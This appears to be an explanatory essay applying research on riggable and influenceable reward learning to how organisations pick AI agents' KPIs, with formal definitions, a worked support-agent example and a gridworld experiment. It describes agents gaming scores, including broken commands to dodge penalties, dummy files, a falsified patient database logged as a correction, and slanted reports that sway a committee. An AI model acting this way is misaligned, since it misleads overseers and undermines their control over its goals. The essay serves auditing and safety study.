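# Riggable and influenceable reward learning when an organisation chooses an AI agent's KPIs

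## Background: an agent that learns its goal while pursuing it

A key performance indicator, or KPI, is a measured quantity by which an organisation scores work, such as tickets closed per day or the share of deliveries that arrive on time. Organisations have long set KPIs for people and departments, and now also set them for AI agents, which are deployed AI systems that act over many steps and whose behaviour results from training or selection on a score. An agent's operators are the people who choose its KPIs and targets. They rarely choose once and for all. They look at how the agent did last quarter and read the reports it wrote, then raise a target or swap one indicator for another. The agent's own conduct therefore influences what they decide to reward next.

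*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two ways this kind of loop can go wrong. A process that determines an agent's goal is riggable if the agent's behaviour can change which goal we should expect the process to produce. It is influenceable if the goal depends on anything other than facts the agent can discover but not change. Every riggable process is influenceable, but some influenceable processes are not riggable. Both terms describe the process, so it can be riggable even if the agent behaves perfectly well. The paper discusses learning agents in general, using a child, a chess player and a small simulated grid as examples. Applying its definitions to KPIs is an extension of that work.

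### Rewards, policies and histories

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, observes the result and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the agent to increase the total reward. For example, a customer-support agent answers messages for a company. Its history is the sequence of its actions and observations up to some point, which here means the replies it sent and the messages it received. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick the next action, given the history so far. The reward function assigns a number to each complete history, which could be the number of tickets closed by the end of the quarter. Counting only tickets whose customers do not write again within thirty days would be a different reward function, and so would the original count with a new target or weighting.

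A reward function can miss what its designers had in mind. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish intended rewards, which would encourage the task people want done, from observed rewards, which the agent actually receives and maximises. It is hard to write a rule that makes the two match. As Armstrong and colleagues describe it, designers usually begin with a simple proxy, then add a requirement each time the agent finds a low-effort behaviour that scores well. Managers who run bonus schemes often face the same problem.

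This makes it appealing to let the system learn its reward function from people. In one method, a person watches two video clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the one that comes closer to the goal, and the system infers a reward function from many such choices. People can then correct a bad proxy as its faults appear, but the method relies on what they can see. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells a case in which a robot was supposed to learn to grasp an object while human raters watched from a single camera angle. The robot learned to hold its claw between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp and earned the raters' approval.

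### When the learning happens on the job

Learning a reward function and maximising it are usually separate stages. If learning ends before maximising begins, nothing the agent does later can change what it is supposed to maximise. In online learning, the two happen at the same time. The agent's actions affect the feedback people give it, and that feedback affects the reward function, which determines how much reward all its actions earn. The agent can therefore gain by changing feedback that was meant to inform it.

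Ordinary learning about facts does not have this feature to the same degree. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) explains the difference by noting that an agent learning values already has some, and these affect how it learns the rest. The tactics it lists are mostly mundane. An agent could choose which questions to put to which people, ask them when the respondent is tired, word them ambiguously, or lead with a hypothetical case that tends to produce the answer it needs. More extreme tactics include bribery, threats and taking over the communication channel. Armstrong's April 2018 post *Reward function learning* compares the situation to looking up the right answer on a list. The list behaves very differently if the reader can also write on it, and it is easy to miss when a read-only list has become writable.

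Training on live feedback is already commercial practice. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company behind the coding tool Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, on real users' responses and ships a new version as often as every five hours. Composer learned to exploit the scoring in two ways. The team had been discarding examples with invalid tool commands, so the agent learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the scoring did not penalise code it had not written. The engineers changed the scoring both times.

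Nothing in their account suggests that Composer acted in order to bring about those changes, which removed easy ways to earn reward. Still, the reward function it ended up with depended on what it had done under the earlier one. This is the dependence to look for, and it can arise without scheming, because training strengthens whatever behaviour has scored well, whether or not the system has any model of the people scoring it.

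### From cake or death to the two parents

The idea predates the 2020 paper. By October 2012 Armstrong had posted a thought experiment called *Cake, or death!*, after an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent is evenly split between two goals, baking cakes and causing deaths. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may ask its programmer which goal is right. It has already worked out that the programmer would answer "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score one. If it doesn't ask, it will stay half committed to each goal, cause three deaths and score one and a half. Because the second score is higher, it doesn't ask. The flaw is in the update rule, which changes the agent's goal when the programmer answers but not when the agent works out what the answer would be.

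In June 2016, *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility* added a second person to the story, so the agent can choose whether to ask Happy Harry, who will say cake, or Gory Gertrude, who will say death. In March 2018, Armstrong asked readers for more examples in *Intuitive examples of reward function learning?* and offered some that were closer to working life. They included a chief executive who must maximise the share price with a policy that the board has to approve, and a shopping assistant that must maximise the seller's revenue from products to which the customer gives four or five stars. The board's approval and the customer's stars are supposed to limit the optimiser, but the optimiser can also influence them. Around this time, "riggable" replaced "biasable" because "bias" already had too many meanings.

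The shortest illustration dates from May 2018, and Armstrong and colleagues point to it in a footnote. A bot guards the private part of an internet forum. It earns reward for letting in users who have a right to enter, which it checks by asking for a password. As long as the bot can only check passwords or send one fixed message requesting them, the check works as intended. If it can send any message it likes, the policy that earns the most reward is to tell every user the password and then admit them all. The rule for access is the same, and the bot has only gained the ability to write freely. A company gives its support agent a similar ability when it lets the agent draft the quarterly summary that the KPI committee reads.

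The 2020 paper's running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The parent's answer settles the question. Reward is easier to earn in banking, which has a reward of 10, compared with 1 for medicine.

Suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. The process is then riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. A child trying to maximise reward will ask the mother.

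Suppose instead that the parents agree, but the child does not know what they agree on. Asking either parent reveals an existing fact that the child's choices cannot change, so the learning process is uninfluenceable.

In the awkward case between these, the child does not know what either parent thinks, and all four pairs of answers are equally likely. Whichever parent the child asks, the chance of hearing "banker" is one half, so the child cannot change the odds and the process is unriggable. But the process is still influenceable, because in two of the four possible families the parents disagree, and there the child's choice of parent decides the career.

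Influencing an outcome can matter even when the odds stay the same. Armstrong's post *Rigged reward learning* gives the example of a domestic robot whose owner will come home in an hour and set a switch to "tidy" or "cook", with equal probability. If the robot sets the switch at random now, the odds don't change and it gains an hour of work, but the owner's opinion no longer affects which task it does.

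In all three versions of the family story, the child follows the same rule of doing as the parent says. Armstrong and colleagues would call that rule the learning process. For each complete history, it assigns a probability to each reward function being the one adopted. The versions differ in the prior, which is the set of probabilities given to the possible environments before anyone has observed anything. An environment is one complete way in which the world, including the parents, could respond to the child.

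The same holds for KPIs. Suppose the head of operations and the head of customer care can each set the support agent's KPI for the coming quarter, and the agent chooses which of them to ask. If operations always picks tickets closed and customer care always picks problems that stay solved, the agent can get the easier KPI by asking operations. If nobody can predict either manager, and all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the agent cannot improve its odds of getting the easier KPI, but its choice of whom to ask still determines the KPI whenever the two would disagree. If both managers read the KPI off a contract that the company signed last year, asking either one only reveals the KPI already set there. An auditor could not tell these cases apart from the written procedure alone, and would also need to know how predictable the managers are.

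Most real processes will probably fail the stricter test. In the second of his 2018 posts titled *Reward function learning*, Armstrong warns that anything involving human feedback is generally both influenceable and riggable, because the agent's actions affect the feedback. Passing the test doesn't make a process good either, so a KPI that no agent can influence may still be a bad one. The household robot in the same post can learn its task by asking an adult or by asking an infant who answers at random, and both rules are equally uninfluenceable.

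### Gaming a KPI, corrupting it, and affecting which one is chosen

Influence over the choice of KPI is easy to confuse with two better-known problems.

KPI gaming means scoring well on a KPI already chosen without doing the work it was meant to measure. For example, a support agent games its ticket count by closing tickets after a useless reply. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve AI models on 40 simulated workplace tasks, each with an explicit KPI, and found gaming of this sort. Some agents created dummy files to get past a validation check.

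An agent can also corrupt the recorded value. In one of the same tasks, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial. The database held 55 patients, of whom 30 qualified and 25 had a laboratory value just above the cut-off. An agent running on the model Minimax-M2.7 overwrote all 25 values and logged the change as a data quality correction. The KPI may have been sensible in this case, and the failure was in the data used to measure it.

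Across the twelve models, the share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from zero to 62.8 per cent. Li and colleagues built loopholes into some of the tasks on purpose, so these figures do not estimate how often violations happen in deployment. They also do not show how organisations choose KPIs, because in every task the KPI is in the instructions from the start and does not change.

An agent can affect which KPI its operators choose even when every figure is accurate and no KPI is gamed. Suppose the operators try out both candidate KPIs for a month before choosing one. The support agent does very well on tickets closed and poorly on problems that stay solved, so the operators conclude that the second KPI is not yet realistic. A tighter definition of either KPI would not have prevented this, and an audit of the records would have found nothing wrong.

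Everitt and colleagues make similar distinctions in their theory of reward tampering. They don't count gaming as tampering, and they separate interference with the information a reward function receives from interference with the function itself, including the feedback that trains it. Choosing KPIs based on an agent's conduct is a form of that feedback. But they use "tampering" to mean improper influence, which breaks a condition the user was relying on, while calling a process riggable doesn't imply that any influence is improper. An honest and useful pilot study can make a process riggable if the study's expected result depends on how the agent conducts it.

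A single act can fall into more than one of these categories. A falsified figure corrupts this quarter's KPI and may also influence the committee's choice of the next one. Gaming a KPI can also affect that choice, because operators who notice the gaming tend to change the KPI, as Cursor's engineers changed Composer's scoring. If the reward that shapes an agent's behaviour keeps accumulating after such a change, the agent gets less reward when operators notice the gaming, and behaviour that hides the gaming also keeps the easier KPI in place.

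## Writing down how the organisation chooses its KPIs

An audit of KPI choice starts with a written description of the procedure: who chooses the KPI, when, from which candidates, on what evidence, and who may change the choice later. A meeting calendar may be enough to establish who chooses and when. The rest probably requires interviews, because a list of approved KPIs leaves out the ones somebody would suggest after a bad quarter, and minutes that record only a "review of performance" don't show which documents the committee read or who wrote them.

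An organisation could avoid most of this by fixing one KPI permanently, but it would lose the three advantages that *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists for updating a reward function while the agent works. The designer can react to what the agent does, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and the agent can pick up evidence of the designer's wishes from its surroundings. All three kinds of information depend on the agent's behaviour, so the description of how the organisation chooses its KPIs has to cover that behaviour too.

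### A support agent and its committee

Suppose a company's support agent writes a report at the end of the quarter. A committee reads it and picks the agent's KPI for the next quarter, either ticket closure (C) or customer retention (T). The numbers here are invented. After a straight report, the agent would score 10 if the committee picked C and 2 if it picked T. The agent can also slant the report, for example by opening with the closure figures and moving the figures on lost customers to an appendix. Slanting takes effort, which lowers the agent's score by one point under either KPI, to 9 under C or 1 under T.

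The agent may face any of three kinds of committee:

| Kind of committee | Probability | Picks after a straight report | Picks after a slanted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm for closure | 50% | C | C |
| Swayable | 40% | T | C |
| Firm for retention | 10% | T | T |

The committee therefore picks C with probability 0.5 after a straight report and 0.9 after a slanted one.

In the formalism of Armstrong and colleagues, a history is a sequence of actions and observations, h = a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₙoₙ, and it is complete when it has all n steps. Here the report is the only action and the committee's announcement is the only observation, so n is 1 and there are four complete histories (straight then C, straight then T, slanted then C, slanted then T). The next quarter's work adds no further steps, because the scores already represent the best the agent could do in it.

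An environment μ gives the probability of each next observation, given the history so far and the agent's latest action. Each kind of committee is one environment, and the prior ξ assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The reward function R_C gives 10 to any history with a straight report and 9 to any with a slanted one, while R_T gives 2 and 1 respectively. Both functions assign a reward to all four histories, including those in which the committee picked the other KPI.

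The learning process ρ gives P(R | h, ρ), the probability that R becomes the agent's reward function after the complete history h. Here that probability depends only on the announcement, so P(R_C | h, ρ) is 1 if h ends in C and 0 if h ends in T, and the reverse holds for R_T.

The auditor's questions then map onto the formalism as follows:

| Question | Where the answer goes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
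| Who chooses? | The environments μ, with their probabilities in ξ | Three kinds of committee |
| When? | The step at which the choice enters the history | Straight after the report |
| From which KPIs? | The reward functions to which ρ can give some probability | R_C and R_T |
| On what evidence? | The parts of the history to which the choosers respond | The report |
| Who may change it later? | The length n of a complete history | Nobody, so n = 1 |

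An organisation can easily list too few KPIs in the row on candidates. Armstrong and colleagues include every reward function that has a non-zero probability after some complete history, even a history that the prior rules out. "Tickets closed" with three possible targets counts as three entries. A KPI that the committee would adopt only after a data breach also belongs on the list.

ρ has to give the KPI that finally counts, so a complete history must cover any later changes to the committee's choice. If the finance director can overrule the committee in week six, the history has to run past week six and include whatever the agent does after the committee's announcement that the finance director might notice before deciding.

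In the evidence row, the auditor has to write down both the figures and how the committee gets from them to its choice of KPIs. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* points out that a preference is not simply a fact about the world. Anyone who updates beliefs about preferences therefore needs bridging assumptions about what a person's behaviour reveals. KPI committees rely on such assumptions too. When retention falls, one committee might conclude that the agent should work on it, while another might decide that it is outside the agent's control and drop it as a KPI.

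ρ takes only complete histories because, partway through a history, the probability of a given choice can depend on what the agent does next. Just before the agent writes its report, for example, the probability that the committee will pick C is 0.5 if the agent is going to write a straight report and 0.9 if it is going to slant it. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the 2020 paper, notes that an unriggable process is unambiguous on partial histories too.

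The prior also determines how much anyone can learn from the record afterwards. Suppose the file shows a slanted report and then the choice of C. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the committee was swayable is 0.4 / 0.9, or about 44 per cent. In the other 56 per cent of cases, the committee would have picked C anyway. An auditor with the file, the right prior and a full confession from whoever configured the agent still cannot tell whether the slant changed the committee's choice.

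### Two causal graphs

Armstrong and colleagues draw the situation as a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from one thing to another that may depend on it. In the graph for a general learning process, the reward function descends from the policy:

```
policy π       →  actions       →  history h
environment μ  →  observations  →  history h
history h      →  reward function R
R and h        →  reward r
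```

Each action and observation can also depend on the history before it. The arrows lead from π through the actions and the history to R, so the agent's choice of policy may affect which reward function it ends up with.

In the graph they would prefer, one line is different:

```
policy π       →  actions       →  history h
environment μ  →  observations  →  history h
environment μ  →  reward function R
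R and h        →  reward r
```

Now no path leads from π to R. The policy still affects how much reward the agent earns, and it affects what the agent finds out, but R itself depends only on the environment. A rule called η gives the probability of each reward function in each environment. The agent cannot see μ directly, so it works from its history:

P(R | h, η, ξ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ), summed over the environments μ.

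The agent uses what it has seen to judge which environment it is in, then looks up the reward function that goes with each possible environment. A learning process is uninfluenceable if some η reproduces it in this way for every complete history.

An auditor who tries to fill in η for the support agent gets stuck at the second row of the table. The auditor can assign R_C to a committee that is firm for closure and R_T to one that is firm for retention, but can't assign either to a swayable committee until the agent has written its report. If a contract signed last year had set the KPI, every environment would have a KPI and the second graph would fit.

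According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can do so and doing so raises its reward. They warn that a missing path in such a diagram rules out this goal, but a path that is present shows only that the dependence is possible. For example, a committee might receive the report and never open it. Leaving out an arrow is therefore a stronger claim than including one, and it is the claim for which an auditor needs evidence, such as proof that the report never reaches the people who choose the KPIs.

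The auditor should also check the last line of both graphs. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that an incentive which never enters an agent's decision problem has no effect on its behaviour, however anyone describes it. A KPI that appears on a slide but isn't used to train the agent, select between versions of it or instruct it is not the agent's reward function in any useful sense. The auditor should find out which number is used in these ways, because it may not be the one the committee thinks it chose.

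### Routes from the agent to the choice

Reports and dashboards are the obvious way for the agent to influence the committee, because the agent writes the evidence that the committee reads. It can do this even if every figure is correct. For example, an agent that builds a dashboard decides which chart comes first and what period it covers, and these defaults may outlast any single report. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the same pressure when language models are trained on human ratings. They argue that, without special measures, such training may lead a model to win raters over by flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information.

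An agent's working records can have the same effect without any report. *AdaPRA* (2026) has a model write the scoring criteria for data-science agents from real runs by such agents. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) starts with a generic rubric, or list of criteria, and has a model revise it after seeing which past runs the rubric misjudged. The method then freezes the rubric and applies it to new runs. The present agent's policy can influence the criteria if the organisation repeats the exercise every quarter on that agent's logs, but not if the runs came from another agent and the criteria were frozen before the present agent started work.

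Some organisations may ask the agent to propose its own KPIs. In *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write a rubric for each task and then an answer, with part of the reward depending on whether the answer met the model's own rubric. To discourage the model from writing only a few trivial criteria, they added a reward for rubric length, which peaks at ten criteria and falls to zero at five or fifteen. The model can still earn this reward with easy criteria. When the self-written rubric was the only standard for the answers, the answers improved on instruction-following tests, but the accuracy of a separate judging model that used the rubrics fell from 71.7 to 68.1 per cent. When outside reference rubrics were the standard, its accuracy rose to 74.6 per cent. These results show that good answers are poor evidence of good criteria when the same model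 writes both. They don't show that the model made its criteria easier on purpose, or even that the criteria were easier.

Checking the criteria against outside evidence seems to help. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) reports that using verified successes and failures to train how an agent writes rubrics raised the agent's success rate on a set of crafting tasks from 72.3 to 74.8 per cent. A KPI committee could likewise test an agent's proposed KPI on past quarters, to see whether it picks out those that went well by a measure the agent did not help define.

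When past scores set the next target, the agent's policy can affect the reward function without the agent persuading anyone. Suppose the rule is that next quarter's target equals this quarter's result plus five per cent (again an invented figure). An agent that closes 50 tickets a day will face a target of 52.5, and one that closes 40 will face 42. If the agent's reward depends on beating the target, it has a reason to close fewer tickets now. Managers may like such a formula because it leaves no room for discretion, but that also makes the next target predictable.

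The agent can also reveal or hide an exploit. In a small simulated grid that Everitt and colleagues use, an agent is supposed to collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Passing the user's square corrects the mistake. An agent that plans to preserve its current reward function walks round the user and keeps collecting rocks. A support agent that games its ticket count has the same reason to hide this from the committee. It can also benefit from revealing an exploit. If it truthfully shows the committee how easy it would be to fake retention figures, but says nothing about ticket closures, the committee may drop retention as a KPI.

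The choice of whom to consult also matters, as with the child who could ask either parent. *Learning and manipulating learning* gives an example in which the timing of the question matters too. An AI has to find out whether people prefer cake or death, and it can ask two guards, one of whom lies. Under one rule, it immediately asks a guard at random and takes the answer as the truth. Under another, it first works out which guard is honest and asks only when it is sure. The agent can exploit the second rule, although it sounds more careful. If the AI is almost sure which guard is honest and expects an answer it would rather not hear, it can stop investigating and never have to ask. A company that tells its agent to confirm the KPI "once it has established who owns it" has written the same rule. The description should therefore record who decides when the agent has to ask, along with the names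 of the people it may ask.

### The committee belongs in the environment

A diagram that limits the environment to customers and tickets, with the committee outside as a judge, hides the dependence the auditor is looking for. Carroll and colleagues instead track both the state of the world, s, and the state of the evaluator, θ, at every step. The evaluator's state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. A single transition rule gives the probability of the next s and θ, given the current pair and the agent's action. A system trained to maximise its evaluations has to model both states implicitly, since both affect its score.

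In their toy example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who rates this at −100 at first and at 100 once converted. If the system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, its best policy over any period longer than two steps is always to show him the conspiracy theories. The calculation treats Bob's opinions like any other part of the world that the system's actions can change.

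There is also a technical reason to describe the committee itself: its average behaviour shows whether the agent can shift the odds, but not how often the agent's report decides the KPI. An auditor could record only that C has probability 0.5 after a straight report and 0.9 after a slanted one. The three kinds of committee give these figures, but so does a population in which 40 per cent of committees always pick C, 50 per cent pick C only after a slanted report, and 10 per cent pick C only after a straight one, perhaps because they notice the slant and resent it. In this second population, the report decides the KPI in 60 per cent of cases instead of 40.

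The committee can be modelled as part of the environment whether or not it has a settled opinion. If it has one, that opinion is a hidden fact the agent can learn, much as *reward function learning the learning process* treats a robot owner's intention to have it cook or wash as a hidden part of the robot's environment. If it doesn't, the hidden fact is how the committee would respond to each report. Comparing formalisms takes some care, because *comparing reward learning reward tampering formalisms* shows that Armstrong and colleagues use "environment" for what Everitt and colleagues split into the environment and the intended reward function.

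A reader who commented on *Learning and manipulating learning* would go further and model the human supervisor's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment. The reader imagines a fixed reward function that counts the supervisor's smiles. The learning process is unriggable because it has only one possible result, yet the agent has a strong incentive to drug the supervisor. The criticism seems right as far as it goes. If a KPI is itself a rating by the committee, such as a satisfaction score, then fixing it stops the agent from influencing the choice of KPI, but the agent can still influence the committee. If an auditor gives the committee its own node in the graph, the graph will show both kinds of influence.

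### Whose probabilities?

The verdict on the process depends on whose probabilities the 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in the example are. In the 2020 paper, Armstrong and colleagues use the agent's probabilities and assume that the agent knows the causal graph and the relevant probabilities when it selects its policy. In the introductory post, the programmer presumably sets ρ, neither the programmer nor the AI knows the true environment, and the AI has a prior over the possibilities. An auditor would have another prior.

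Suppose the auditor has attended a dozen of these meetings and believes that committees ignore the report, with half of them firm for closure and half firm for retention. On that view, C has probability 0.5 whatever the agent writes, and the process looks safe. If every report at those meetings was straight, the auditor's experience cannot count against this view, because the 50/40/10 prior also gives C a probability of 0.5 after a straight report. The two priors differ only on what happens after a slanted report, which the auditor has never seen, so a record of straight reports is weak evidence that a committee is firm.

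The agent may also learn things that the auditor never considered. *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* returns to the case in which neither parent offers better odds, but replaces the child with a robot that finds one parent's diary. Once the robot has read it, the two ways the parents could disagree will probably no longer be equally likely, so the robot can improve its odds by choosing whom to ask, even though the parents and the rule haven't changed. A workplace agent can learn similar things from shared calendars, old minutes and the committee's chat channel. The description of the process should therefore list what the agent can read about the people who choose its KPI.

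Many deployed agents probably have no explicit prior. Training can still favour whichever reports led to easier KPIs with the operators involved, as it favoured Composer's broken commands. For such an agent, it makes more sense to read ξ as the frequency of each kind of operator during training. Those frequencies may be wrong for the next committee the agent meets, so it may slant reports for a committee that can't be swayed.

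Giving the agent a more convenient prior can be risky. Everitt and colleagues warn that when an agent treats feedback as evidence about what people want, its conclusions are highly sensitive to its prior and to its assumptions about how people's wishes produce their feedback. The designer has to supply those assumptions, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so cannot learn them from data. The commenter also worries about a prior under which nobody can influence the choice when somebody plainly can. An agent with such a prior has strange beliefs about its surroundings, so it might behave unsafely or just very inefficiently.

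In practice the auditor will have to work with several priors: their own, one for an agent that has read everything it can access, and one based on the operators who appeared in training. If the process looks safe only under the auditor's own prior, that result mostly reflects how little the auditor knows about the committee.

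## Testing whether the agent can push the choice towards an easier KPI

The support agent slants its report, which raises the chance that the committee picks ticket closure (C), the easier KPI, over customer retention (T) from 0.5 to 0.9. This shift alone makes the process riggable. Showing that a process is unriggable is harder than showing that it is riggable, because the definition covers every policy the agent could follow and every stage at which it could act.

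### The expected reward function must not depend on the policy

Armstrong and colleagues average the reward functions, weighting each by the probability that the learning process ρ gives it after a complete history h_n:

e_ρ(h_n) = Σ P(R | h_n, ρ) R, summed over the reward functions R.

The average is itself a reward function. Each R is in effect a list of numbers, one for every complete history, and anyone can scale such lists and add them up. A process is unriggable for the prior ξ if, at every partial history h_m, the sum

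Σ P(h_n | h_m, π, ξ) e_ρ(h_n), taken over the complete histories h_n,

is the same for all policies π.

For the support agent, a straight report gives 0.5 R_C + 0.5 R_T and a slanted one gives 0.9 R_C + 0.1 R_T. The difference is 0.4 (R_C − R_T). R_C is 8 higher than R_T on every history, so the difference isn't zero and the process is riggable.

The condition applies to the reward function, and the amount of reward can still vary. If last year's contract sets the KPI, the process is unriggable even though an agent that works well gets more reward than one that works badly.

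Because the definition uses an average, it also permits some changes in the odds. For example, an agent's reward might be the number of tickets it closes minus a target of 40, 50 or 60. One policy leads to a target of 50 for certain, and another leads to 40 or 60 with equal probability. Both give the same expected reward function, so the agent gains nothing by choosing either policy for its effect on the target. If the company instead pays a fixed bonus for reaching the target, the expected reward functions differ, because an agent that closes 45 tickets has a 50% chance of the bonus under the second policy and no chance under the first.

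The condition extends conservation of expected evidence, a rule about ordinary evidence, to goals. Under that rule, nobody can expect new evidence to raise their confidence in a claim. If a manager gives a product a 50 per cent chance of success, and a survey could move that to 80 or to 20, the manager must consider the two results equally likely, since the average has to be 50. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the expected reward function in an unriggable process is similarly a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value whatever the agent does. The agent may learn a great deal about its goal, but it can't know beforehand in which direction the evidence will shift its estimate. The slanted report breaks this rule because the agent can predict, before writing it, that slanting will lead to C nine times in ten.

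The condition has to hold "at every partial history" because a process can look safe at the start when it isn't. Suppose half of all committees pick C only after a slanted report, while the other half notice the slant and pick C only after a straight one. An agent that always slants its report gets C half the time, and so does an agent that never does. But an agent that first reads the minutes of past meetings, and learns from them which kind of committee it faces, can get C every time. An auditor who compares only the two fixed styles of report would miss this, so the comparison has to include policies that gather information before choosing a style.

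### When influence pays

A policy's value is its expected reward under whichever reward function the agent ends up with. A straight report has a value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, and a slanted one has a value of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. An agent that maximises this value will slant its report, even though slanting lowers the reward by one point under either C or T.

Armstrong and colleagues say an agent sacrifices reward with certainty when it follows a policy whose best possible result is worse than the worst result of some other policy, on every reward function the process could adopt. They illustrate this by adding a penalty to the story of the child whose mother is sure to say banker and whose father is sure to say doctor. The child now loses one point for asking the mother, whatever she answers, but still asks her and gets 9 instead of 1.

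The paper doesn't give a rule for when influence pays, but one follows from its value formula. Let p be the probability of C after a straight report and q the probability after a slanted one. Let S be the score the agent can attain under T, G the extra score it can attain under C, and c the cost of slanting. A straight report is worth S + pG and a slanted one is worth S − c + qG, so slanting pays when

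(q − p) × G > c.

In words, the shift in probability times the gap in attainable score has to exceed the points lost by slanting. Here the product is 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 and the loss is 1, which leaves the 2.2-point difference between 6 and 8.2. With more than two KPIs, the product is replaced by the sum of each KPI's attainable score times the change in its probability. If slanting loses more points under one KPI than under another, c is the average loss, weighted by the KPIs' probabilities after slanting.

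An auditor can also use the rule to find the smallest shift that would make the slanted report worthwhile for the agent. In the example it is 1/8, or 12.5 percentage points. This threshold depends heavily on how long the KPI lasts. If the committee's choice stands for four quarters, the gap grows to 32 while the loss from the slanted report stays at 1, so a shift of just over 3 points is enough. The threshold also depends on the agent's abilities. If the agent becomes as good at retaining customers as at closing tickets, it has no gap to exploit, even if the committee is as easy to sway as before.

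*The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) contains a similar calculation for a regulator who offers incentives for choosing a sustainable alternative. The regulator infers each agent's profile from its past behaviour, and an agent can imitate another profile to make a favourable offer more likely. The calculation compares the gain from the better odds with a cost of manipulation. The agents in that model don't plan for long-term rewards, so they would overlook the gain from keeping an easy KPI for a whole year. A trained AI system may well plan for such rewards.

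The cost c is probably the weakest of the three restraints on the agent. A person who slants a report spends an evening on it and risks some embarrassment, whereas a language model can reorder a summary at almost no cost. When c is close to zero, almost any shift towards an easier KPI gives the agent a net gain.

### Why riggable processes lead to wasted reward

Proposition 6 of the 2020 paper is that if a reward-learning process is unriggable, the policy that maximises its value never sacrifices reward with certainty.

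The proof works by contradiction, and the support agent's numbers illustrate it. Under R_C a straight report earns 10 and a slanted one 9, so a threshold of 9.5 separates them. Under R_T they earn 2 and 1, so the threshold is 1.5. The threshold for a mixture of the two reward functions is the same mixture of their thresholds. In an unriggable process both reports lead to the same mixture, so the same threshold applies to both. The straight report's value is above it and the slanted report's is below, so slanting can't be the best policy.

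With the actual committee, the two reports lead to different mixtures. The threshold is 5.5 for the straight report and 8.7 for the slanted one. The slanted report is worth 8.2, which is below its threshold, but the straight report is worth only 6, and the proof no longer applies.

Theorem 7 establishes the stronger result that a process is riggable if and only if there is some relabelling under which the value-maximising policy sacrifices reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces the reward functions on the committee's list with others, in a way that preserves weighted averages, and leaves the committee's procedure unchanged.

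To prove it, Armstrong and colleagues consider the last point at which the agent's action can still change the expected reward function, where two actions, a and b, lead to different expected reward functions. The proof relabels so that every reward function gives one point less after a than after b. It also sets the rewards so that a is worth 1 under the reward function a leads to, while b is worth 0 under the reward function b leads to. The agent therefore takes a, even though b would have given one point more under every reward function on the list. For the other direction, relabelling never makes an unriggable process riggable, so Proposition 6 still rules out any sacrifice.

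For the support agent, this construction gives a closure KPI with a reward of 2.5 after a straight report and 1.5 after a slanted one, and a retention KPI with rewards of −2.5 and −3.5. The gap between the KPIs is 5, so slanting gains the agent 0.4 × 5 = 2 in expected reward by shifting the choice towards closure, and loses it 1 under either KPI. With two KPIs, the construction always sets the gap so that the gain from influence is twice the loss, which here means narrowing it from 8. If slanting shifted the probability by only one percentage point, the construction would need a gap 200 times the loss. The theorem guarantees that such KPIs exist mathematically, but not that any company would consider adopting them.

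Good conduct by the agent is still poor evidence that the procedure is sound. If the deduction for slanting rises to 4 points, the agent writes straight reports, because slanted ones are now worth only 5.2. But the committee is as easy to sway as before. If next year's candidates include two KPIs more than 10 points apart, the agent will again score higher by slanting its reports.

An agent that maximises the value of ρ behaves just like one with a single fixed reward function, which here would assign rewards of 10, 2, 9 and 1 to the four histories. Armstrong and colleagues note that nobody can tell from that function whether the process behind it is riggable, so the auditor has to find out how the committee responds to different reports.

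### Pointless questions and questions never asked

The paper also reports experiments in which agents learned to exploit a riggable process. A robot moves on a grid of four squares by three. Money is one square north of its starting position, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. The banker's reward function gives 10 for reaching the money, the doctor's gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for each move. An episode ends when the robot reaches the money or the stethoscope, or walks into a wall.

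The first parent the robot reaches tells it which reward function is correct. If it asks nobody, its reward function remains an equal mixture of the two. Armstrong and colleagues trained the robots by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates how much reward follows each action in each situation. They ran each set-up 1,000 times and compared the standard agent with a counterfactual agent, whose goal is whichever reward function the mother would name if asked.

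In one experiment, the mother always says banker and the father always says doctor. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money and earns 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. The standard agent walks to the mother, hears the answer it could already predict, walks back and takes the money, earning 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. Going straight north would have been better under either reward function. But the standard agent can count the money in full only after the mother has answered, so it values the direct route at only 4.9. The workplace equivalent would be an agent that runs a two-week pilot whose result it can already predict, because the committee grants the easy KPI only to agents that have run one.

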